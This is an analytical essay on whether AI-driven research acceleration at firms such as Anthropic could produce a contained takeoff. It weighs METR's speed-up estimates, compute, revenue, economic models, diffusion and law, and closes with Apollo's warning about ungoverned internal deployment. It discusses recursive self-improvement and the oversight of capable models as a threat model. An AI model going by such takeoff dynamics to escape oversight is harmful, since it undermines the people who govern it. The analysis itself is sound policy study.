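Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports a much larger number. In the second quarter of 2026, each engineer contributed eight times as many lines of code per day as in the company's earlier years. Anthropic cautions that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, calculated that if the new lines are as good and as concise as the old ones, standard economic models all imply that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' effective output (Kwa 2026). Others at METR disagreed with his assumptions and conclusion.

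Anthropic stated in its August 2026 risk report that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code merged into the company's production systems, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Leading research also involves choosing questions and interpreting results. Mowshowitz quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated from Anthropic's internal data and projected that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027, and that near-full automation was plausible by the end of that year. That trend implies that people were still leading the research in late 2026.

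The introduction to Naam's *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026) includes a post reporting that OpenAI researcher Noam Brown called AI that can do AI research the company's top priority by a wide margin, above making models that sell. This indicates where OpenAI is directing its effort, but not what share of its research AI already leads.

Employees' own estimates are a poor measure of progress. In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic staff estimated, on average, that the company's best internal model had sped up their own work about twelvefold. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents reported a median threefold gain in speed from AI tools but only a 1.4- to 2-fold gain in the value of their work. The two can differ because some of the tasks that people do faster are worth little.

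Anthropic's February risk report relied on a staff survey, but METR (2026) reviewed the report and found that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because the sample was small and the questions were too coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR still agreed, based on evidence from outside the report, that the model in question, Claude Opus 4.6, posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research.

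### Anthropic's threshold

In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of 2. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate of just under 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version and judged that the public report understated the acceleration overall. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

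Estimates of a twofold speedup matter because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling increasingly capable models, defines a threshold of "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes two conditions for meeting it. Anthropic must observe or expect progress in overall capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that automated research is responsible, rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs.

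Anthropic said in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, thinks the company has already crossed it. The published evidence makes this plausible but does not prove it. METR compared recent progress with the whole period from March 2024 to October 2025, when progress may have been slow, while the policy refers to the fastest earlier rate. METR's estimate also covers only well-specified tasks, while the policy covers capabilities overall.

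### From doubled progress to a tenfold speed-up in labour

Cotra also argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more, perhaps tenfold.

The first step separates better software from bigger training runs. Effective compute is the product of software efficiency and training compute, so their growth rates add. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to supply all the extra growth. If software provided half of the earlier progress, it must now improve three times as fast for the total rate to double. If it provided two thirds, it must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra considers a range of 2.5–3 reasonable, then widens it to 2–3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain. This step assumes that gains on Anthropic's index correspond to gains in effective compute.

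The second step estimates how much more research labour would produce this software speed-up. Research also requires compute for experiments, and Cotra assumes that labour and compute matter equally, with an elasticity of substitution of 1. Research output is then proportional to the square root of the product of labour and experimental compute. If experimental compute follows its previous trend, labour must increase by the square of the speed-up, so a speed-up of 2 to 3 times requires 4 to 9 times as much labour.

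The answer changes a great deal with the assumptions, as the following calculations show.

| Assumption about research | Labour needed for software to improve 2 times as fast | 3 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, elasticity 1 (Cotra's case) | 4 | 9 |
| Labour has a weight of 0.55, elasticity 1 | 3.5 | 7.4 |
| Compute has a weight of two thirds, elasticity 1 | 8 | 27 |
| Equal weights, elasticity 0.7 | 5.4 | 26 |
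| Experimental compute rises in step with labour | 2 | 3 |

The third step allows for ideas getting harder to find. A developer that progresses faster uses up the easy discoveries faster, so it needs more and more labour to hold the new pace. Suppose that software efficiency normally triples each year and that research input has to triple each year to keep this up. A developer that starts at double speed with 4 times the labour would need about 7 times the labour after three months, 12 times after six, and 36 times after a year. Cotra's tenfold figure therefore depends on how long AI has been driving the acceleration. Cotra assumes several months, which fits METR's view that other factors were important in late 2025.

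Cotra compares the result to a time warp in which Anthropic's researchers get ten days for every day that passes outside. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve less, because they would duplicate work and have to coordinate. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls this kind of gain *serial labour acceleration*. A company has a fourfold acceleration if it would be equally happy to swap its AI for technical staff who did everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. When Anthropic reported a fourfold productivity gain earlier in 2026, Redwood Research thought it very unlikely that the company had reached even a fourfold serial labour acceleration.

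Cotra notes that tenfold is close to the twelvefold average in the Slack polls, but this is weak support given METR's view of the polls. Cotra calls the tenfold figure very uncertain and says it could be substantially too high or too low. It depends most on the assumption that experimental compute did not grow unusually fast. If compute had grown as much as labour, a two- or threefold gain in labour would have been enough, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find.

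Cotra argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. That extrapolation requires the software loop to accelerate, which a large speed-up today does not guarantee.

### Research without a clear answer

METR warned that the acceleration might not extend to "messy" tasks whose success is hard to define. AI research includes many tasks with measurable results, such as making training code run faster. It also includes many messy ones, such as choosing a new research direction, which may not prove right or wrong for years.

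METR tested some of this more open-ended work in its November 20 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). METR usually rates a task by how long people take to complete it, and on its original tasks, the length that leading models could handle doubled every four months. The update adds much longer tasks and others that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers considered none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

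Designing evaluations is part of AI research, and METR's staff are unusually well qualified to judge it. The failure suggests that AI can take over much of the work of carrying out a study while contributing little to choosing the study.

Kapoor and colleagues found the same weakness when they asked agents to do open-ended AI research. Expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers that the leading agents produced. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between tasks that a computer can check and open-ended tasks. They argue that most tests of progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors with little or no human help, cover only the first kind. They plan to repeat their own test as models improve.

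These rejections do not contradict METR's estimate. Kapoor and colleagues tested whether agents could do research by themselves, while METR estimated how fast a company full of expert researchers progressed with AI to help them. A scientist who can test ten ideas in the time one used to take may progress much faster, even if the AI could not have chosen any of them. But the first premise requires AI to take over more of the research over time. If people still have to supply the judgement, they will limit the pace once AI has made everything else quick.

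Better judgement may also matter less to AI research than to other sciences. A developer can try many methods on small models and keep those that raise a score. Neither the papers nor METR's new tasks show how much that approach can achieve, and Anthropic redacted the evidence about which parts of model training have sped up most.

### Whether the loop can sustain itself

Ramez Naam, a science fiction author who writes about technology, accepts that AI is helping to improve itself but doubts that this will lead to an intelligence explosion. Naam estimates that the feedback loop would need to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. Naam argues that keeping up the present pace already takes exponentially more resources, so better AI may only offset the growing difficulty of the work. Naam also argues that higher benchmark scores bring sharply diminishing returns in real research,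 and that data from OpenAI suggest the loop is weak.

Naam's essay, published in September, five weeks before METR's assessment, relied partly on the absence of any signs of runaway acceleration. METR's results weaken this point because they came from internal models that outsiders could not measure. They do not refute the essay's larger claim, because a feedback loop can double the pace of progress and still fade if each gain in capability adds less to research than the next gain requires.

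Other estimates put the loop much closer to the threshold, which Cunningham and colleagues calculated as a 15% gain in research productivity for each point on the capabilities index. A tenfold gain over the 16 points they considered would average about 15.5% per point, just enough to meet it. But if Anthropic's internal models had gained more than 16 points by October, the same tenfold gain would average less per point. The dispute therefore depends partly on numbers that Anthropic has not made public.

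Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, finds that modest gains in capability have added much more research labour than expected, which suggests that AI could fully automate AI research sooner. The evidence that progress would then keep accelerating on fixed compute is weaker, according to Davidson, who had earlier doubted that compute shortages would stop a software takeoff. A roughly twofold speed-up rules out the view that extra labour is nearly useless without extra compute, but a shortage of compute could still limit progress later.

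If software at Anthropic really is improving 2.5 to 3 times as fast without unusual growth in experimental compute, the elasticity in the constant-elasticity model with equal weights can't be 0.5, because that value allows at most a doubling. It could still be 0.7. The speedup may therefore be large enough to rule out the most pessimistic models, but models that predict a slowdown at the next stage remain plausible.

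Davidson also notes that some of the recent speed-up may have come from new methods, especially reinforcement learning, in which models improve by trial and error. If so, progress was easier for a while, and AI researchers contributed less to the speed-up. Even if the loop never accelerates by itself, Davidson expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times faster, and thinks society could not handle that.

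### Compute, money and customers from outside

The speed-up happened inside one firm, but that firm's stock of chips was not fixed. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that once AI had made researchers more productive, Anthropic would have had a strong incentive to give them proportionally more compute for experiments. Researchers gain little from coding an idea in an afternoon if they then have to wait weeks for the chips to test it.

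Tadepalli uses a model that gives labour a weight of 0.55 and research compute a weight of 0.45. If both inputs rise by the same proportion, their contributions follow that ratio, so METR's 80% divides into 44% from AI and 36% from the extra research compute. The argument relies on Anthropic's incentives rather than a record of what the company did. If Anthropic could not expand research compute quickly, AI accounts for a larger share.

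Cotra and Davidson both assume that labour sped up while compute did not. If research compute also grew faster, the tenfold estimate for labour is too high, and Anthropic's doubled pace is weaker evidence that AI can keep improving on the chips a developer already has. The doubled pace would still support the first premise, because AI gave the company a reason to run more experiments, but it would support the second much less.

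METR confidently excluded faster growth in training compute. It tentatively separated AI from other causes, such as hiring, but published no figures for individual stages of training. Its 80% figure does not separate the work of AI from the extra research compute that Tadepalli thinks AI made worth buying. METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between improving capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped the check before METR reached a conclusion.

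METR's two questions did not cover how much Anthropic's customers contributed, though those customers pay for much of the expansion. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* puts the growth in leading AI companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, at 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and an annualised 8-fold in early 2026. Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year.

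The takeoff could still count as contained, because the definition allows a developer to buy compute. But reliance on outside suppliers and customers affects who could interrupt it. If most of the speedup came from AI labour using chips that Anthropic already had, a chip shortage or a fall in sales would slow the company only gradually. If the speedup required the extra research compute, suppliers, customers and governments have more influence over the pace, and Tadepalli concludes that the case for regulations restricting research compute is stronger.

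## Whether large economic output can stay within a few firms

A developer can build a better model in private, but the model adds to economic output only when someone buys what it produces or invests in producing more. The third premise, that a few firms can produce large output without widespread reorganisation elsewhere, therefore depends on who those buyers and investors are.

### Who buys and who pays

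Gross domestic product (GDP), the standard measure of a country's output, adds up final purchases: household consumption, investment, government spending, and exports minus imports. An input that one business sells to another counts only as part of the value of the final product.

Suppose a cloud company buys $70 billion of chips and rents them to an AI developer for $30 billion. The developer sells $40 billion of AI services to other businesses, which then sell consumers an extra $50 billion of goods. The payments total $190 billion. If everything happens in one country, GDP rises by only $120 billion, which is the sum of the chips, counted as investment, and the extra consumer goods. If the businesses had bought the AI services but sold nothing extra, GDP would have risen by $70 billion. The $40 billion they spent on AI services would have come out of their profits or replaced other costs.

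Statisticians also count a developer's internal research in GDP as investment, but they generally value it at cost, so a takeoff in capability could add almost nothing to the output figures. If AI made a laboratory's research ten times as productive for the same money, measured GDP would barely change until the laboratory sold something.

Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports figures from the leading AI developer's stock market listing filings. Anthropic's revenue was $16.28 billion in the first half of 2026, 14 times as much as a year earlier. About 80% came from businesses that pay according to how much they use. Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving its customers and $9.7 billion, about 60% of its revenue, on computing and infrastructure for developing future models.

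Fried's *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (2026) reports that half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, pay Anthropic $100,000 a year. Those customers spent less than 0.1% of their total expenses on it in the third quarter. Fried also cites an analyst's figure of almost $1.5 trillion for annual software spending by businesses outside China. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) puts Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, which is about $67 billion at an annual rate. Anthropic could grow about 22-fold by capturing that entire software market. To grow further, it would have to sell something else, most likely a replacement for labour.

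Some of the money circulates among a few firms. Nearly half of Anthropic's first-half revenue came through online marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which are also its investors, compute suppliers and competitors. These marketplaces are sales channels, though, and other businesses still buy most of what they sell. The investment is more circular, because cloud companies put money into Anthropic, which commits to renting their computers. This still adds to GDP when somebody builds a data centre. But the investment has always had outside funding, because the cloud companies get much of their money from advertising, online shopping and other customers.

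In principle, large economic output could stay within a few firms. If AI and robots ran chip factories, and the owners put all the proceeds into more factories, each new factory would count as investment in GDP even if households bought nothing extra. This is Forethought's chip production loop, which would require a great deal of land, power and equipment.

### Anthropic's share sale

The other source of outside money is the capital markets. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation*, reports that Anthropic priced 980 million shares at $83 each on November 18, 2026. The company sold about 956 million of them, raising about $79 billion before fees, and existing shareholders sold the rest. It was the largest initial public offering ever. The company was worth about $1.75 trillion by the end of the first day's trading, according to ABC News' *Anthropic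 pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026).

Neither the money Anthropic raised nor the rise in its value counts as output. The sale moved savings from investors to Anthropic, and GDP rises only when somebody spends that money on newly produced goods or services. The first day's trading added $250 billion to Anthropic's value, which made its shareholders richer but did not pay for any chips.

Anthropic plans to spend far more than it has raised. Ortutay reports that it has signed leases and other deals for $900 billion of computing power and infrastructure, including $70 billion in the next 12 months. Reports on the October filing gave totals from about $640 billion to $800 billion, depending partly on whether they included chip leases. Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. The proceeds of the share sale bring that to about $210 billion, enough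 for three years of spending at next year's rate but less than a quarter of the total commitment. Customers, lenders or new investors will have to provide the rest.

So far, customers have paid most of Anthropic's bills. The company had spent little of the money it raised because it took in $3.9 billion more cash than it paid out in the first half of 2026. Ortutay says it is unprofitable under standard accounting rules, but Mowshowitz attributes the reported loss of about $80 billion to a rise in the company's own value, which increased what it owed on paper to investors holding convertible notes.

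A takeoff inside a few firms would be vulnerable to their customers' ordinary business decisions. Kahn notes that Anthropic must pay for much of its cloud spending regardless of how much compute it uses, while many of its customers can cut back or leave with little or no notice. In June, it had about $10.8 billion in contracted sales still to deliver and had committed to at least $475 billion in cloud purchases. If customers decided that AI was not worth the price, they could slow the company's research without government action.

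Investors have less direct influence. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company's co-founders will hold 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, and a trust run by people with no financial stake will generally choose a majority of the board. New shareholders can sell their shares or refuse to buy more, but they cannot outvote the founders. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as a plan for recursive self-improvement, which Anthropic says it needs to keep up with its rivals. The public can therefore fund a takeoff without gaining any control over it, and the company could arrange this under existing securities law.

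### The case for a "diffuse and salient" takeoff

If customers have to pay for the takeoff, it matters what they want to buy. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue in an Epoch AI essay that most of AI's economic value will come from ordinary work across the economy, and much less from research.

American labour productivity, or output per hour of work, grew by about 1.9% a year from 1988 to 2022. The Bureau of Labor Statistics attributes only 0.2 percentage points of this to research funded by private firms. Erdil and Barnett estimate that public research contributed about as much again, because it is smaller in scale but has wider benefits. Both kinds of research together would then explain about 20% of productivity growth. More and better equipment explains about half, and the rest comes from sources such as better management, practice on the job and the spread of know-how between firms.

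They then compare elasticities of output, or how much output rises when one input rises by 1%. The elasticity for labour in the United States is about 0.6, and they think the one for research is about a fifth of that. At those values, doubling all labour would raise output by about 52%, compared with about 9% for doubling research. American employers also spend about 20 times as much on all labour as on research labour. And a firm that makes a discovery captures only part of the benefit, so a developer should earn more by selling AI that does everyday jobs than AI that does research.

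Erdil and Barnett also argue that research jobs are hard to automate fully. They list 14 tasks that medical scientists do, and judge that abstract reasoning alone would be enough for only six. The others include preparing tissue samples and handling toxic materials. An AI that could do the whole job could probably do many easier jobs too, and employers would have automated those first. They therefore expect the takeoff to be diffuse (spread across the economy) and salient (noticed by most people, especially through lost jobs). If they are right, governments and the public will have been dealing with AI for years before growth takes off.

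The comparison of elasticities assumes that labour and research grow by the same proportion, which weakens it because they would not do so in a contained takeoff. A developer might expand digital research a thousandfold inside its data centres, while even a tenfold expansion of all labour would require robots in every industry. At a research elasticity of 0.12, a thousandfold increase in research multiplies output by 2.3, while a tenfold increase in labour multiplies it by 4. But Erdil and Barnett also mention a higher research elasticity of 0.3, from work that attributes to research all the growth that extra labour and equipment do not explain. At 0.3, the thousandfold increase multiplies output by almost 8. Neither research figure is a forecast, because nobody has observed an increase that large and much research needs laboratories as well as thought, but they show that the conclusion depends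 on which input AI can expand most.

There are also good reasons to expect AI research to be automated before most office work. AI researchers are expensive, so replacing them is worthwhile even if the AI costs a lot to run. Mistakes are tolerable in their work, since one good idea can make up for many failed experiments. No licensing body requires a human to do it, and developers have detailed records of how their own staff work. Events have partly supported this view. METR judged that Anthropic's progress had doubled, mostly because of AI, while the company's Fortune 500 customers were spending less than a thousandth of their budgets on its products. But people were still leading the research, so Erdil and Barnett may still be right that AI will be doing many ordinary jobs by the time it can do all of a researcher's.

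Economic value is also a poor guide to power. Faster progress in AI, chips, hacking and weapons could give a company or a country a large military advantage while adding little to GDP. This is a good reason to take the weak conclusion, about capability, seriously, but it doesn't support the strong conclusion, which requires large economic output.

### Tasks that people still do

Even if AI took over much ordinary work, the tasks left to people could limit output. Jones and Tonetti (2026) model this in *Past Automation and Future A.I*. In their model, every task is essential, and plenty of one cannot make up for a shortage of another. They call the scarcest tasks "weak links".

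Suppose AI becomes infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share *s* of the economy's costs, and nothing else changes. Output is then multiplied by:

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Software accounts for about 2% of American GDP. Jones and Tonetti put all cognitive work, meaning whatever a remote worker could do on a computer, at about a third. The formula gives these results:

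| Elasticity (σ) | Output after infinite automation of software | After infinite automation of all cognitive work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.007 times | 1.14 times |
| 0.5 | 1.02 times | 1.5 times |
| 0.75 | 1.06 times | 3.4 times |
| 0.9 | 1.2 times | 38 times |

Jones and Tonetti prefer an elasticity of 0.3. At that value, infinitely productive software would raise GDP by less than 1%, and infinitely productive cognitive work would raise it by a little under a fifth. Software is the industry that AI developers are best placed to take over, so the small gain from it counts against the strong conclusion. If the elasticity were 0.9, the same calculation would support that conclusion.

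The formula leaves out the possibility that automated thinking could help automate the remaining tasks. In a fuller version of the model, automation produces more ideas, the ideas improve machines, and better machines take over more tasks. Jones and Tonetti run this version under two assumptions about how fast machines improve.

In one scenario, machines keep improving relative to people at the rate seen across American private business, about 3.6 percentage points a year. Income per person in 2060 is then only 13% higher than it would be with constant growth. In the other, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, at 9.5 points a year. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Unless some essential tasks always need people, income would become infinite before 2060, which means the model breaks down.

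If people always had to do 5% of tasks, the ceiling on output would be much lower. With an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.3, infinite productivity in the other 95% would multiply output by about 3.6. Growth would then slow to the rate at which people get better at the remaining tasks. Jones and Tonetti give examples of work that could stay human for decades, including rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and helping an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night.

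These numbers are uncertain. To measure past automation, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and judge how far firms had automated them in each period, a method they call "heroic". When they halve the resulting rate of automation, their estimate of how much faster machines improved than people did in private business falls from at least 3.6 points a year to at least 0.1. They also warn in the March 2026 draft that its figures may change.

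The historical evidence behind the model is more persuasive. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if American firms had automated no new tasks after 1950, but had kept improving the machines they had, the economy would have lost 87% of the later productivity growth that did not come from extra labour or equipment. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026) argues that growth will accelerate only once AI has taken over the vast majority of weak links, but that harm could come sooner. An AI that excels only at software engineering cannot run a hospital, but somebody could use it to break into one part of the financial system and damage the rest.

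### From invention to diffusion

In the model, a firm can switch to a machine as soon as the machine becomes cheaper. Real firms also have to learn about the machine, trust it and rearrange their work around it. *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, is based on four stages through which AI comes into use. Invention produces new AI methods, such as large language models, and innovation turns them into products. Adoption is the decision to use a product, and diffusion is its spread through the economy.

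They argued that each stage has its own speed limit. Invention requires experiments, and the argument over compute is about how much they slow it down. Innovation requires testing products until they work reliably outside the laboratory. Adopters need a reason to spend the money and take the risk, and diffusion often requires whole organisations to change how they work. For example, factory owners who installed electric motors gained most after rebuilding their factories around the motors. A developer controls invention and much of innovation, but other people control adoption and diffusion.

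In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor expected transformative effects to take decades and rejected fast-takeoff scenarios. In their November 2026 restatement with Rishi Bommasani, they are more open to rapid progress in the laboratory and expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they also say that adapting to advanced AI will require "dramatic institutional change". They criticise both people who assume that superintelligence will remove every obstacle and people who want to keep existing professions and rules exactly as they are. Their position is compatible with the weak conclusion but contradicts the strong one.

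Software is a good place to test this question, because programmers took up AI early and need few outside permissions. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief told them in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. Output was measured by the number of pull requests, or proposed code changes, that each engineer completed per month. The company was an unusually favourable case, with unlimited use of commercial AI tools.

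It came close to the target in April 2026, ten months later. Developers produced about 12% more pull requests when they first started using AI, and the number kept rising as they gained experience. Work then piled up in review, where each reviewer had to handle about twice as many changes. Automated review overtook human review, and the remaining human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. The share of changes that the company later reversed stayed flat. This suggests that a company can automate much of a human bottleneck within months without an obvious loss of quality. He and colleagues are confident that AI raised output but less sure by how much, because developers chose when to adopt it.

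A pull request is still some way from a finished product. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each person who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from a year earlier. For developers using all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work unsupervised, the gains shrank at almost every step towards release:

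| Measure of output | Multiple of previous level |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits, a measure of coding activity, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces at one stage and the human effort needed at the next. This is close to the value that Jones and Tonetti use for the whole economy, though it measures something narrower. The study covers tools available up to early 2026 and provides little evidence about software that companies write for their own use. If later tools can review, test and release software as well as write it, the gap between growth in commits and growth in releases should shrink.

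The wider economy also shows some signs of gains from AI. The running review *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* had found no effect in national statistics, but its March 2026 update reports signs of one in revised American data.

### Entering other industries

All of these delays arise only if AI has to work through existing companies. A developer could instead enter an industry itself, or supply new firms built around AI that take customers from the old ones. Hanson's imaginary firm UberTool planned to do this. It was going to replace its competitors, so it did not need them to learn anything or reorganise.

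The programmer studies give this reply some support. In the study by He and colleagues, the gains were larger in code projects started since 2022 and barely visible in older ones. A new company would have no old code to work around and no old review habits to change. A very small workforce can also bring in a lot of revenue. Fried reports revenue of $6.6 million per employee at Anthropic, close to the $7.2 million at Nvidia, although the companies that make Anthropic's chips and run its data centres do much of the work behind its revenue. A developer could also enter an industry by buying a company already in it. At a valuation of $1.75 trillion, Anthropic could pay for most companies with its own shares, subject to the usual competition reviews.

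But changing who owns a business does not change which tasks need people. A developer that bought a construction company would still need electricians until robots could do the wiring, so the ceiling in Jones and Tonetti's model would still apply. By entering an industry itself, a developer can avoid a possibly long delay caused by slow managers, but not the delay caused by work that AI cannot yet do.

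Competing with its customers could also cost a developer the revenue that pays for its research. An insurance company that uses Claude might well stop if Anthropic started selling insurance. Five customers provided about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and nearly half of its first-half revenue came through marketplaces that its rivals run. A developer with enough money could ignore this risk, but one with $900 billion of commitments and customers who can leave at short notice would have to be careful. It might do better to wait until its models were so far ahead that customers had no real alternative.

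Supplying new firms avoids that conflict, but then the output no longer stays within a few companies. If AI-based accountants, insurers and design studios replaced the old ones, those industries would work differently, even though no old firm had reorganised. This is institutional change by the definition used here, because it replaces settled organisational practices across the economy. It could happen much faster than persuading existing firms to adapt. The third premise fits best with developers owning the new businesses themselves.

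### A new drug and a new app

Owning the business also doesn't remove the need for approval from outsiders. How much remains depends on the industry, as two products show.

| | New drug | New phone app |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to test | Drug regulator and an ethics board | None |
| People needed for tests | Volunteers, doctors and hospitals | Test users, if the developer wants them |
| Permission to sell | Drug regulator | App store owner |
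| Who pays | Patients, insurers and public health systems | Users, advertisers and businesses |
| Final decision to use it | Doctor and patient | User |

Suppose a developer sets up its own drug company and its AI designs a promising medicine in a week. In the United States, the company must send its plans to the Food and Drug Administration before testing the medicine on people, and may start after 30 days unless the agency objects. An independent ethics board has to approve the trial, hospitals have to take part, and volunteers have to consent. After the trials, the agency decides whether the company can sell the drug. Then insurers have to agree to pay for it and doctors have to prescribe it.

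None of these steps requires a new law, and the agency can already approve AI-designed drugs, but the steps take time. If a trial has to show that patients live longer, researchers must wait to see whether they do. AI could design better trials and run several at once, but a thousand promising drugs would still need a thousand sets of volunteers. For approval to become much faster, regulators would have to accept other kinds of evidence, such as computer simulations. Kapoor and colleagues want researchers to work out what stands in the way of such testing and how regulatory institutions should change. In medicine, AI-designed products can reach patients under existing rules, but a takeoff in output would probably require new ones. Kapoor and colleagues also cite resistance to driverless cars, which they describe as safer than human drivers, and bans on legal advice from AI.

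An app needs no government approval, though it must comply with general laws on matters such as privacy and fraud. The main gatekeepers are Apple and Google, which run the largest phone app stores, and Google is a rival AI developer. A company that disliked their terms could offer its product on a website instead. If removing official approvals were enough to produce a boom in output, the boom should have appeared first in apps.

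Demirer and colleagues examined Apple's and Google's phone app stores, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge, a site for downloading software. The number of new apps rose broadly from mid-2025, most sharply at Apple and Chrome. But the total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by ratings or downloads, did not rise in any of the four stores, and a larger share of new apps failed to reach even a modest audience. The extra apps may have been poor, or people may have needed time to find them, and the data are not enough to tell which. So far, AI has made it much easier to supply apps, but it has not given people more time to use them or more reason to switch.

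Many business services are more like the app than the drug, because a company can usually change its bookkeeper, translator or advertising agency without asking a regulator. It also buys their work to save money rather than for entertainment. A few developers could therefore take over much of this market by charging less, and their customers would have to do little more than change supplier. If the developers eventually took over all cognitive work, including the parts that now need a licence, Jones and Tonetti's formula would give a one-time gain in GDP equal to about nine years of growth at 2% with an elasticity of 0.3, or about 60 years with an elasticity of 0.75.

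## Whether existing law is enough

The claim that existing law permits a contained takeoff could mean either that developers need no new legal right to go ahead or that no current law could restrain them. These two meanings need separate tests, because people can start many activities without permission and still end up in court over them.

### The rights a developer already has

A developer needs a company that can own property, raise money and sign contracts. In Delaware, where Anthropic and many other large American firms are incorporated, anyone can form a company by filing a short document. State law requires at least one human director but no minimum number of employees, and it does not limit how much of the work software may do. A company could hand nearly all its research to AI without changing its legal form.

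Company law is more of an obstacle when a charity is involved. OpenAI began as a non-profit, and when it wanted to restructure, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, investigated for a year and a half. *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) lists the concessions the state won: OpenAI would use charitable assets for their intended purpose, give priority to safety and stay in California.

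Ordinary contract law covers most of what a developer buys, including the $900 billion of computing that Anthropic has agreed to pay for. New data centres also need permits and grid connections, which existing planning and utility laws govern.

The rules are less settled when AI agents make the contracts themselves. Nearly every American state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999. It lets automated systems form a contract even if nobody has reviewed the terms, but it doesn't make clear whether a company must honour a deal that its agent made against instructions. A small Canadian case points towards holding the company responsible. In 2024 a British Columbia tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about a discount. Similar rulings elsewhere would make careless agents expensive, but they wouldn't stop a developer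 from using agents.

A developer also has to keep rivals from taking what it makes. Copyright and patents are a poor fit for automated research because American appeals courts have held that an author or inventor must be human. Trade secret law has no such requirement. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, information qualifies if it is valuable because others do not know it and its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, fit this description well. The protection is incomplete, since a rival may legally use an algorithm it discovers for itself, and California generally refuses to enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. These gaps affect which developer leads, but they do not affect whether capability takes off.

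Copyright in training data is a bigger uncertainty. In June 2025 two federal judges in San Francisco ruled on it. William Alsup held that Anthropic could train on books it had bought, but could not keep a library of pirated ones. Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the writers suing it had made the wrong arguments, and suggested that training without permission would often be illegal. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the piracy claims, about 1% of the $141 billion it had raised before going public. If courts eventually ruled that training without permission was illegal, developers would probably have to buy licences or replace some of their data, but they would not have to wait for a legislature. The effect on the software feedback loop would be smaller still if AI researchers were trained mainly on the company's own records.

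Finally, a company can legally run software on machines it owns or rents. None of the state and European laws discussed below requires a developer to get approval before training a model or using it to develop the next one. However, the federal government did use export controls in June 2026 to make Anthropic withdraw two models.

So capability can take off without new enabling law, but large economic output may require it because fields such as medicine and law have licensing rules.

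### Apollo's warning

In the Apollo Research report *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (April 2025) argued that governance "appears absent" for the most important use of AI, its deployment inside the companies that build it. They expected the most advanced systems to exist first, and perhaps only, inside those companies. A company that could automate its own research would gain a compounding advantage and have reasons to keep its best systems to itself.

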